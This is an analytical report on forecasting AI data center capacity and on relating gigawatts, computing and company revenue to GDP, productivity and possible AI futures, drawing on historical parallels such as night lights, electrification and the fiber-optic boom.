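SemiAnalysis's record doesn't settle whether its forecasts are accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that their forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. They also predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026 and count this as a success, although in June they could only compare the prediction with CoreWeave's own target.

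Both sides would first have to agree on what to count, including whether to measure IT power or facility power (43 GW of IT power is 52 to 60 GW of facility power) and whether to count a building when it is finished or when its computers run, which may be months later. Most of the answer should then be visible well before the end of 2027. A building that opens by December 31 will usually need its roof by early August, so a satellite survey that month would give a rough upper limit on the capacity that could open by year-end. Checking how many of the 40 campuses were on schedule would also test SemiAnalysis's main evidence. Running fans, utility load data and company reports could then show how much of the capacity was in use.

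### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters underestimated US data center capacity in 2025, even when they had only months to go.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, United States | About 40.5 GW | 47 GW | 16% more than forecast |
| BloombergNEF, Texas | 7.4 GW | 8.9 GW | 20% more than forecast |
| S&P Global, United States (made in June 2025) | 58 GW | 64.4 GW | 11% more than forecast |

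The last row comes from S&P Global (2026), whose total includes cryptocurrency mines. The two firms' figures for what already existed differ by 17 GW, much more than either firm's forecasting error, so a forecast should be scored against the same firm's later count.

BloombergNEF raised its forecast for US data center capacity in 2035 from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026. Over a similar period, the IEA's forecast for the world's data center electricity use in 2030 rose only from 945 to 950 TWh.

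Part of the difference comes from the target year, since forecasts for 2035 can vary more than forecasts for 2030. But BloombergNEF also raised its 2030 forecast by 52% between December and July, so its method must account for much of the difference.

BloombergNEF's forecast starts from a list of announced projects. The December increase came mainly from new early-stage projects, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). From December to July, the list grew by 101 GW and the forecast for 2035 by 88 GW. The firm allows for power shortages and slow developers, but new announcements still raise its forecast almost one for one.

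The IEA forecasts electricity consumption starting from server shipments, which speculators can't inflate by filing grid requests. It noticed the surge in projects but judged that shortages of chips and energy equipment made the faster scenarios less likely before 2030. It sees more room for growth after that.

Both approaches have some support so far. BloombergNEF was right to revise its numbers upward. In December 2025 it expected Texas to reach 14 GW in 2035, according to Axios' *The data center boom upwardly revised* (2025), but S&P Global now expects 13.5 GW there in 2026. The IEA says that the world's data center electricity use grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projections.

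The two forecasts for 2030 are compatible only if much of the new capacity is lightly used. US data centers used roughly 200 TWh in 2025, about half of what 47 GW would use at full power all year. If 118 GW also ran at about half power in 2030, it would use a little over 500 TWh. The IEA's total would then leave about 440 TWh for the rest of the world, up from 285 TWh in 2025. At 70% of full power, the US capacity would use 724 TWh, and data centers elsewhere would have to use less than they did in 2025 to stay within the IEA's total.

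Other forecasts are just as far apart. BloombergNEF's analysts say outside estimates of US capacity in 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW, with S&P Global's estimate above 180 GW. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) notes that recent estimates exceed the highest ones from a year earlier. Forecasts for individual companies are still too new to check for accuracy. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projected that OpenAI's US Stargate sites would grow from the 0.3 GW then running to more than 9 GW by 2029.

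Repeated underestimates are a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast's range, but they don't show that the next forecast will also be too low. Developers keep announcing projects until investors lose confidence, so a forecast based on announcements would probably be near its highest just before a bust.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an analyst has a list of 120 projects of 500 MW each and wants to estimate how much capacity will be open at the end of 2028. The list is invented, and the shares of projects expected to open are judgments that fit the build times above. A site with only a grid request has almost no chance of opening within two years, while one with a roof needs about five more months.

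| Stage at the end of 2026 | Listed (GW) | Share open by the end of 2028: low, central, high | Central forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid request only | 40 | 0%, 2%, 5% | 0.8 |
| Permits approved | 10 | 10%, 25%, 50% | 2.5 |
| Land cleared | 6 | 50%, 70%, 90% | 4.2 |
| Roof finished | 3 | 85%, 95%, 100% | 2.9 |
| Cooling installed | 1 | 95%, 98%, 100% | 1.0 |
| Total | 60 | | 11.3 |

The central forecast is 11.3 GW, less than a fifth of the list. The range depends on whether projects succeed or fail independently. If they do, the variance of the total is the sum over the stages of:

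number of projects × share × (1 − share) × 0.5²

This gives a standard deviation of 1.4 GW and a 90% range of about 9 to 14 GW. But a turbine shortage, a credit squeeze or a statewide pause would affect many projects at once. Using the low share at every stage gives 7.5 GW, and the high share gives 16.4 GW. This wider range better reflects those shared risks, and an analyst could narrow it by finding out which projects depend on the same pipeline, lender or grid operator.

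The same list shows why long-range forecasts change so much. If developers filed another 40 GW of grid requests, the central forecast for 2028 would rise by only 0.8 GW. For 2035, an analyst might reasonably give those projects a 20% chance of being built, which would add 8 GW to the forecast.

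## Comparing physical measures with economic ones

A forecaster who predicts the right number of gigawatts still has to work out what they mean for the economy. Nearly every measure connected with AI grew in 2025, but by amounts ranging from 17% for data center electricity use to about 12-fold for one company's revenue.

### Growth in 2025

The table compares the main series. The OpenAI revenue data come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's finance chief. The Anthropic revenue data come from a draft of its IPO prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The figure for US output is rounded and comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

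| Measure | Growth in 2025 | What it compares | Source | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | About 2% | Inflation-adjusted GDP over the year | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Economic effect |
| Data center electricity | 17% | World consumption over the year | IEA | Electricity |
| AI-focused electricity | 50% | World consumption over the year | IEA | Electricity |
| Capital expenditure | 70% | Spending by the biggest cloud companies | Epoch AI | Chip factories and data centers |
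| AI computing added | 2.7-fold | Chips sold during the year | Epoch AI | Computing |
| AI computing in total | 3-fold | All chips sold by year-end | Epoch AI | Computing |
| Active users | 3-fold | Major model providers | IEA | AI work done |
| OpenAI's revenue | More than 3-fold | Annualized rate at year-end | Friar | AI work done |
| Model providers' revenue | 5-fold | Major model providers | IEA | AI work done |
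| Anthropic's revenue | About 12-fold | Total for the year | Almazora | AI work done |

The periods don't match perfectly. The IEA gives the growth in users and in providers' revenue "over the past year", which may not be the calendar year.

Computing grew faster than electricity use at AI-focused data centers because newer chips do more with each watt, and probably also because the sites the IEA classes as AI-focused run ordinary computers too. Electricity use at all data centers rose by only 17% because AI-focused sites started from a quarter of the total. The total is therefore a poor way to track AI, since it mostly reflects other uses such as email, video and company databases.

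Spending grew by 70% while the computing that companies added grew 2.7-fold. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more money should buy about 2.2 times as much computing. The rest of the growth may have come from the big cloud companies putting more of their budgets into AI chips, or from other buyers growing faster than they did.

Capital expenditure also appears in the accounts of whoever owns the equipment, which is often not the company that uses it. Soto and colleagues warn that the big cloud companies lease more and more of their data centers, so their capital spending could increasingly understate the buildout. Anthropic, an extreme case, has contracts for $630 billion of computing and equipment, but Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found capital expenditure of only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

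The fastest-growing series are the smallest in dollars, so percentage growth is a poor guide to the size of an economic change unless the starting point is known. Anthropic grew 12-fold, from roughly $0.4 billion to $4.6 billion, an increase of about $4 billion. The biggest technology companies increased their investment by 70% to more than $400 billion in 2025, at least $165 billion more than the year before.

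The number of users is different because it has a ceiling. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. It could grow at most another eightfold before everyone in the world was using it. After that, AI use could grow only if people and companies did more with it, which a count of users wouldn't measure.

### OpenAI's gigawatts and its revenue

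The closest match between a physical and an economic series comes from OpenAI. Friar reported three years of figures for the company's power capacity and annualized revenue, and argued that revenue directly follows available computing. Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. The last two columns use Epoch AI's conversion of the same gigawatts into H100-equivalents.

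| End of year | Power (GW) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per GW | Computing (H100e) | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion | 400,000 | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | Over $20 billion | Over $10.5 billion | 1.7 million | About $12,000 |

Revenue per gigawatt barely changed while revenue and capacity each grew about tenfold, but this result comes from three pairs of rounded numbers. A capacity of "0.2 GW" could be between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, so the first ratio could be between $8 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt.

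Friar calls the measure that revenue tracked "compute", but it is electric power. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the two years, so its revenue per H100-equivalent fell by around 40%. Each gigawatt could do more computing every year, but OpenAI earned less for each unit of computing, and the two changes happened to cancel. Nothing obvious would keep them in balance if chips improved faster or competitors cut prices.

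The two series also don't cover quite the same business. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue from computers that Microsoft runs, but its gigawatt figures probably exclude those computers. The gigawatts most likely refer to IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Annualized revenue overstates what a fast-growing company earned over the year, because it multiplies the best month by twelve. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's accounts and puts its audited 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, about a third less than the figure in the table. The comparable capacity figure is the average over the year, which was about 1.1 GW if capacity grew at a constant percentage rate. This gives $11.6 billion per gigawatt, so the relationship still holds with audited revenue.

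The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to an annual rate of $40 billion. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 GW of capacity by the end of the year. If its capacity grew steadily toward that range, OpenAI had 3.5 to 3.9 GW in mid-August, which implies annualized revenue of $10 billion to $11.5 billion per gigawatt. The old ratio may still hold, but this calculation can't confirm that because it relies on a forecast of capacity.

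OpenAI's ratio of $10 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt of IT power doesn't apply to the whole industry. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW of facility power, or roughly 23 GW of IT power. At OpenAI's ratio, they would have generated $230 billion a year, about eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing. Companies used much of the rest for other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Meta's users, and they report the revenue from it under other headings.

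### Whether computing drives revenue or revenue drives computing

Friar argues that computing leads to better models, which attract customers, who pay for more computing. She also believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more computing. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its draft prospectus, that the supply of computing will be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. Both companies were asking investors to fund more computing at the time, but the roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips in early 2026 suggests that they really were short of it.

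Anthropic's accounts show that revenue can change substantially without a matching change in computing. The figures in the first row of the table are calculated backward from the reported growth rates. The last row combines third-quarter revenue from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* with computing costs from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Period | Revenue (billions) | Computing cost (billions) | Revenue per dollar of computing |
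|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $0.4 | About $2.4 | About $0.16 |
| 2025 | $4.6 | $7.3 | $0.63 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 | $5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 | Nearly $10 | About $1.70 |

Anthropic earned about 13 times as much revenue per dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of that gain came from a one-time shift from spending mostly on development to serving a large number of customers. The ratio fell in the third quarter because computing costs rose faster than sales.

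Comparing revenue with gigawatts is rougher but leads to the same conclusion. For *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim reviewed an OpenAI memo to investors. In it, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW a year later. Epoch AI cited higher forecasts of 5 to 6 GW. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, or about $6.4 billion per gigawatt. Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion in October 2026. Even with 6 GW, that would be over $13 billion per gigawatt, so revenue per gigawatt at least doubled in ten months.

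The order of events at Anthropic suggests that demand grew before its computing did. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. It then roughly doubled its spending on computing in the second quarter and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center that had been running since 2024. The rental moved computing to a company whose customers would pay more for it, without changing the physical footprint of the world's data centers.

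OpenAI's 2026 results also fit this explanation. The Information attributes the third-quarter jump in revenue, which followed a period of slower growth, to demand for newer models and products for businesses. Steady expansion would have added about 30% to OpenAI's capacity in that quarter, much less than revenue grew.

Revenue and computing each cause the other, but at different speeds. A better model can raise revenue within weeks if there are chips to run it on, while computing takes years to plan. Friar acknowledges that usage sometimes exceeds capacity and sometimes falls short of it. Over two or three years, a company needs more computing to keep growing, and to pay for that computing it must grow or persuade investors that it will. Revenue and computing would therefore track each other closely over the long run, as OpenAI's have, even if neither could be used to predict the other from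 one quarter to the next.

An unexpected delay would be a better test. If a missing gas pipeline made a large site open six months late, the delay would have nothing to do with demand for AI. An analyst could then see whether the company that had planned to use the site lost revenue compared with its rivals.

The link between computing capacity and revenue would probably be weakest in a downturn. About $441 billion of Anthropic's $630 billion in contracts is non-cancellable, according to Tully. If Anthropic's customers left, it would still have to pay for the computing, and builders would have good reason to finish the sites. Capacity could therefore keep rising for years after revenue started to fall.

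### Data centers as a share of GDP

AI already shows up in GDP as investment. According to Epoch AI, computing infrastructure's share of US GDP rose from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022 to 1.4% by the first quarter of 2026. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) originally put the new share at about 1.5% and attributed 0.8% of GDP to AI.

Epoch AI adds up spending on data center construction, computers and networking equipment. The national accounts don't separate AI servers from office computers, so Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and assumes that everything above it is for AI. The resulting estimate is too low if companies have cut spending on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and too high if ordinary spending has also sped up. It follows US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which is somewhat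 reassuring.

Other published percentages are larger. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, calculated that five big technology companies invested about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2% of US output, but these companies also build abroad. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which it compares to 3% of US GDP. That percentage divides a world total by one country's output, though most people would take it as the share of the American economy devoted to AI. The same spending is about 1% of world output.

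For the first couple of years, a data center has the same effect on GDP whether or not anyone uses it, because GDP counts its construction as investment. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data center in the US, including $6 billion of imported servers. GDP includes investment and subtracts imports, so it rises by $4 billion. If customers never arrive, the company will eventually write off the building, but the $4 billion stays in GDP for the year of construction. GDP is a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract the building's lost value later either.

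Once a data center is running, its benefits can be hard to see in GDP, even if it is successful. When a law firm pays for an AI model, the payment is an input to legal services, so GDP excludes it to avoid counting it twice. The benefit appears only if the firm sells more, or if the people and equipment it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue. If the law firm used AI to do the same work at half the price, and the price index missed the change, its measured output would fall.

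The treatment of imports explains much of the disagreement about how much AI is driving US growth. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but this figure includes all software and information equipment, not just AI, and doesn't subtract imports. Klein argues that the real boost from data centers is much smaller than it looks, though the official statistics may also miss some of the activity. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by CFO Dive, estimated that AI contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points from technology investment in 2000, during the internet boom.

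### Jobs and productivity in 2026

If AI were already changing how the economy works, productivity should be rising fastest in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues sorted US industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has been growing faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But it was already growing faster there before the AI boom, and none of the three groups has clearly departed from its earlier trend.

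This is surprising at first, because experiments consistently find that AI makes workers faster at particular tasks. Soto and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too small a part of the job. A programmer who writes code 10% faster won't make the company 10% more productive if the code waits for testing or approval. The experiments also largely cover office work, and an AI tool that helps a programmer may do little for a construction crew.

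Another explanation is that companies are still using AI lightly. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows that a rising share use AI, but other surveys find that few use it intensively. OpenAI has an interest in claiming that its products are already changing companies, yet in January 2026 its CFO, Sarah Friar, described a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value that companies get from it (Estrada 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*).

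The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in its October 2026 prospectus. This growth is better evidence of wide adoption than Anthropic's total revenue, nearly a quarter of which came from two customers in 2025. But it doesn't show that the businesses became more productive.

The evidence on jobs is also limited. In July 2026, US unemployment was moderate by historical standards. Early studies found that AI was affecting young workers, mostly through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Slower hiring is easy to miss in the national unemployment rate, and weak demand or high interest rates could also cause it. Soto and colleagues recommend watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI.

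Computing's share of GDP has doubled without a visible change in national productivity. The technology may need time to raise productivity, or companies may have built more capacity than is needed. Growth in gigawatts doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because construction looks the same in both cases.

### How much energy an AI-driven economy would use

Even a successful AI boom might have only a small effect on energy statistics. The IEA, working with the OECD, modeled how energy demand would change if AI raised productivity task by task and so increased economic growth. The extra growth would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1–4%. Most of that growth would be in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, which use little energy per dollar of output.

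The IEA also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy use. Those savings depend on overcoming many obstacles, but they could roughly offset the increase in energy demand from AI-driven growth. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

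In the IEA's model, AI can transform the economy without rapid growth in total energy use, so flat energy use doesn't show that nothing important is happening. These results apply to moderate growth led by services, and wouldn't hold if AI made it possible to build and run vast numbers of factories and robots.

### Night lights

Economists have used physical proxies before, and some worked well. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared satellite measurements of night lights with GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Where lights grew by 10%, GDP typically grew by about 3%. The paper found that, for countries with poor statistics, the best estimate of growth gave roughly equal weight to the official figure and the one predicted from lights. These combined estimates differed from the official ones by up to three percentage points a year.

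Night lights worked as a proxy for GDP because researchers could calibrate them against reliable GDP figures from dozens of countries. Errors in the two measures also had different causes. A government might exaggerate its GDP, but that wouldn't change how much light its cities gave off. Nobody can calibrate measures of AI data centers this way yet, because no country has well-measured, economy-wide effects from AI to compare them with.

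The lights also had to be where the economic activity was. That is mostly true of street lamps and houses, but not of data centers, which can serve customers on another continent.

More efficient lighting has since complicated the method. LEDs give off more blue light, which current satellites can't detect. *Artificially lit surface of Earth at night increasing in radiance and extent* (Kyba et al., 2017) warned that a city switching to LEDs could appear to dim even if it looked as bright as before to people on the ground.

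### The Li Keqiang index

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of China's Liaoning province, told the American ambassador that local GDP figures were unreliable. Li preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending. *The Economist* later combined the three into an index, which many analysts used to check China's official growth rate.

The Li Keqiang index combines electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending. It suited Liaoning, a province of steel mills and heavy machinery, and for a while it suited China as a whole. In 2015, electricity consumption rose by less than 1% and rail freight fell by more than a tenth, while official GDP grew by 6.9%. Services had just passed half of China's economy, and a bank or a software company needs much less electricity than a steel mill and almost no rail freight, but some analysts concluded that the government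 was hiding a slump.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, used night lights to decide how much weight to give each indicator. They found no evidence that growth had collapsed in late 2015. The original index had failed because the amount of electricity and freight behind each yuan of output had changed. The same problem is more serious for AI, where the work done per unit of electricity changes several-fold in a year instead of gradually over a decade.

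### Electric motors in factories

Electrification is the usual example of a technology whose benefits arrived late. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity growth sped up only in the 1920s.

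Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners usually waited to make this change until an old factory was due for replacement.

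An observer who counted power stations in 1890 would have correctly predicted an important change but misjudged its timing by decades. Counting motors inside factories would have worked much better. David found that growth in motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. For AI, data centers correspond to the power stations, and the number of companies that have rebuilt their work around AI would correspond to the motors.

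AI could spread much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, and a company can start using a model without rebuilding its premises. But typing questions into a chatbot may be more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than redesigning the factory around electricity. Soto and colleagues note that productivity gains from past technologies of this kind have lagged investment by years.

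### Fiber-optic cable

The worst precedent is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Companies laid tens of millions of miles of fiber across the United States, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic grows about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but 16-fold if it doubles every year. Engineers were also learning to send many colors of light through a single fiber, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned.

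In 2001, press estimates put the share of long-distance fiber in use at under 5%. Two of the largest telecom companies, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. The miles of fiber installed had reflected how much traffic investors expected, rather than how much there was. Technology's large contribution to GDP growth in 2000 did not reveal the unused capacity either, because the national accounts recorded the cables at what they cost to install.

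The internet did go on to change the economy, so investors in the fiber boom were wrong more about how fast demand would come than about whether it would. Someone who used cable mileage to predict that the internet would matter would have been right, but could still have lost a fortune by investing on that prediction in 2000.

The price of sending data collapsed as unused fiber piled up, but the AI buildout has so far been different, with the price of renting an AI chip rising in early 2026. A falling rental price for chips of the same age and type would be one of the clearest signs of an AI overbuild, although better chips also push down the price of older ones. An AI bust would leave less behind, because AI chips become uncompetitive within several years, while fiber laid in 1999 could still carry traffic twenty years later.

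### The measures on the five tests

The table applies the five tests to each group of measures and also shows how late the data arrive and how much they change after publication.

| | Physical | Computing | Company accounts | National statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with AI's effects | Weakly | Somewhat better, since it includes hardware efficiency | Revenue fairly well, capital expenditure weakly | Productivity and jobs directly, GDP partly |
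| Lead over those effects | Probably years, length unknown | Shorter than construction | Short for revenue, longer for capital expenditure | None |
| Coverage | About half of AI computing at known sites | Most chips sold | Good for public companies, patchy for private ones | Whole economies, with AI rarely separate |
| Stable conversion | Poor | Poor for software and new kinds of task | Poor | Better, but weak for services |
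| Hard to distort | Buildings yes, grid requests no | Fairly | Audited figures yes, annualized ones no | Mostly |
| Delay | Days for new images, months for meter readings | About a quarter | About a month for public companies | Two weeks to several months |
| Revision | Large for unfamiliar sites | Moderate | Small once audited | GDP changes for years |

National statistics come out faster than people often assume. The Census Bureau publishes its survey of AI use every two weeks. The first estimate of US GDP for early 2026 came out the day after Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reported their spending for the same quarter. Productivity data is a late indicator mainly because AI's effects take time and a single quarter is too noisy to show them.

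The Bureau of Economic Analysis revises GDP on a known schedule and explains the changes. Revisions to satellite estimates are less predictable, as Epoch AI's large correction for Microsoft's Fairwater site showed. An analyst should keep a copy of each set of estimates as published, because comparing old and new figures will otherwise mix real growth with corrections.

Revenue is the quickly available measure closest to the economic effect, but it is also the one companies have the most reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's annualized figure for 2025 was over 50% higher than its audited revenue. A company's investment can also return to it as revenue. Almazora reports that the chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with more than $20 billion of computing capacity, so AMD's own investment may pay for some of its sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each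 invest in Anthropic, supply it and buy from it, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that their incentives may not match its own.

Profit is an even worse guide than revenue. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, mostly because notes that investors can convert into its shares had risen in value. Excluding that and other non-cash charges, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

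Physical measures are most useful as a check on economic ones. Suppose a model provider reported that its revenue had tripled but showed no growth in power or computing. It might have raised prices, moved chips from research to serving customers, or greatly improved its software, and an analyst could ask which. If power and computing tripled but revenue didn't, the most likely explanations would be heavy research, free users or idle chips. These comparisons work best when they cover one company over the same months and use the same definition of power throughout.

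## Telling apart possible futures from physical measures

If AI's electricity use rises by another 50% next year, customers may be putting AI to work, or investors may be paying for data centers nobody needs. An analyst can use the figure to choose between these explanations only after working out what each predicts. Five futures cover most of what people in the debate expect over the next few years.

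### Five futures

Under continued scaling with steady adoption, AI's power requirements keep roughly doubling each year, and customers keep paying for the results. US AI data centers could then need 100 GW by 2030, according to Ostrovsky, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry drew on average in 2025. Training one leading model could take 10 GW, more than the largest US power plant can generate, so companies might have to spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's growth modeling suggests that if AI transforms the economy, demand for computing and power could keep rising well after 2030.

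Overbuilding that ends in a slump looks like sustained growth at first. Companies build for customers who don't arrive in time, and investors then stop paying, as happened with fiber-optic cable. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) from JLL, a property services firm, forecasts that less than 10% of the world's data center space will be vacant. But it warns of oversupply in its fastest scenario, where supply grows by 20% a year, and says that a pullback in AI investment could cut growth to 7%. Vacancy may be a late warning, because a leased hall counts as occupied even if its chips are idle. Projects without customers are an earlier warning, such as Fermi America's proposed 17 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas, which has no tenant, according to Energy Central (2026). Utilities could overbuild too, since their five-year spending plans have grown by 20% in a year, according to the Bulletin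 of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

If the "AI as normal technology" view is right and companies build too early, we would expect slow adoption with idle capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions change slowly, but this doesn't by itself imply empty data centers, because companies could expect the delay and build less. Capacity sits idle only if they plan for faster adoption than they get. Use of AI grows slowly in this scenario, whereas in an overbuild it can grow very fast and still fall short of what companies have built.

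Rapid progress through software alone would leave little new physical footprint, because AI systems would take over AI research and improve algorithms quickly enough to speed up progress on existing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recounts influential essays that project superintelligence from this kind of self-improvement by 2027 or the end of the decade. Forethought, a research group that takes the possibility seriously, says in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that one of the strongest objections is that progress requires large experiments, so a shortage of computing power could hold back research however many ideas the AI systems have.

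Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds evidence for and against a software-driven explosion in AI progress. Some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software improves, and correcting them makes an explosion more likely. But some innovations depend on scale, so fast software progress may require more and more computing power for training. If so, an explosion would leave a physical footprint much like that of continued scaling.

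In an industrial explosion, AI and robots expand the physical economy. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machines it would need are fairly simple to build. The essay uses input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports the same result under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and argues that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back. Both use the same method, so the second result isn't independent confirmation of the first.

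This explosion would be most obvious outside data centers. The United States Energy Association's *AI, Energy Security, and the Strategic Value of Reliable Power* (2026) cites official projections that total US electricity demand will grow 1.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in 2027. Deloitte expects the number of industrial robots installed worldwide to rise 10%, from about 5 million in 2025 to 5.5 million in 2026. If physical output were doubling, both rates would have to be many times higher. Good Judgment Open's *How much net electricity will the US generate in 2026* puts US generation at about 4,304 TWh a year, so even 10% growth would add 430 TWh, about twice what all US data centers use.

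The table turns these arguments into rough readings for the next few years. The numbers are judgments, not published forecasts.

| Future | AI electricity use | Utilization | AI companies' revenue | Most telling sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | Up 50–100% a year | Steady at 60–80% | At least doubles each year | Chip rental prices hold up |
| Overbuilding, then a slump | Up 50–100%, then nearly flat | Falls as new sites open | Grows, but more slowly than capacity | Chip orders and land clearing drop suddenly |
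| Slow adoption | Up 20–50%, slowing | Low for years | Up by tens of percent | Finished halls stay partly empty |
| Software alone | Any rate, possibly flat | Near the maximum | Jumps, or lags if developers keep the best models to themselves | Much better models on the same chips |
| Industrial explosion | At least doubles | Near the maximum | Soars | Robots and total electricity grow by tens of percent |

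Until AI can do most human work, an industrial explosion would look just like continued scaling.

### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Many forecasters define fast AI progress by its effect on economic output. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano described a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that such definitions track the wrong thing.

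Kokotajlo focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some set of AI capabilities would lead to that point after a delay, and some set, possibly a different one, would speed up economic growth after its own delay. The two events would coincide only if both the capabilities and the delays were similar, and Kokotajlo sees no good reason to assume they are.

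The delay could easily be longer for growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run couldn't do that, but it might still be worth the price to a political faction. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that those systems never affected measured output. Kokotajlo gives the historical example of European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth clearly picked up only around 1850.

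AI takeoff can also happen without rapid economic growth. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's major computing centers and uses them to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outwits its opponents, but because it is so expensive to run, the economy grows only gradually for years.

Kokotajlo claims only that output is too loosely connected to the point of no return, not that this point will probably come first. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader cited population figures suggesting that growth was already accelerating by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of the argument still applied.

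Physical measures avoid part of this problem. They change before output does, and AI that was too expensive to transform the economy would still need chips and electricity. Someone who had counted European ships and fortified ports in 1700 would have seen a change that did not show up in the output figures.

The rest of the argument applies to gigawatts as much as to GDP. Gigawatts don't measure what AI models can do. If a government took over existing computing centers, the total gigawatts wouldn't change, and satellite images would show the same buildings. If progress came from software, the dangerous capabilities could arrive between two quarterly updates of the chip data.

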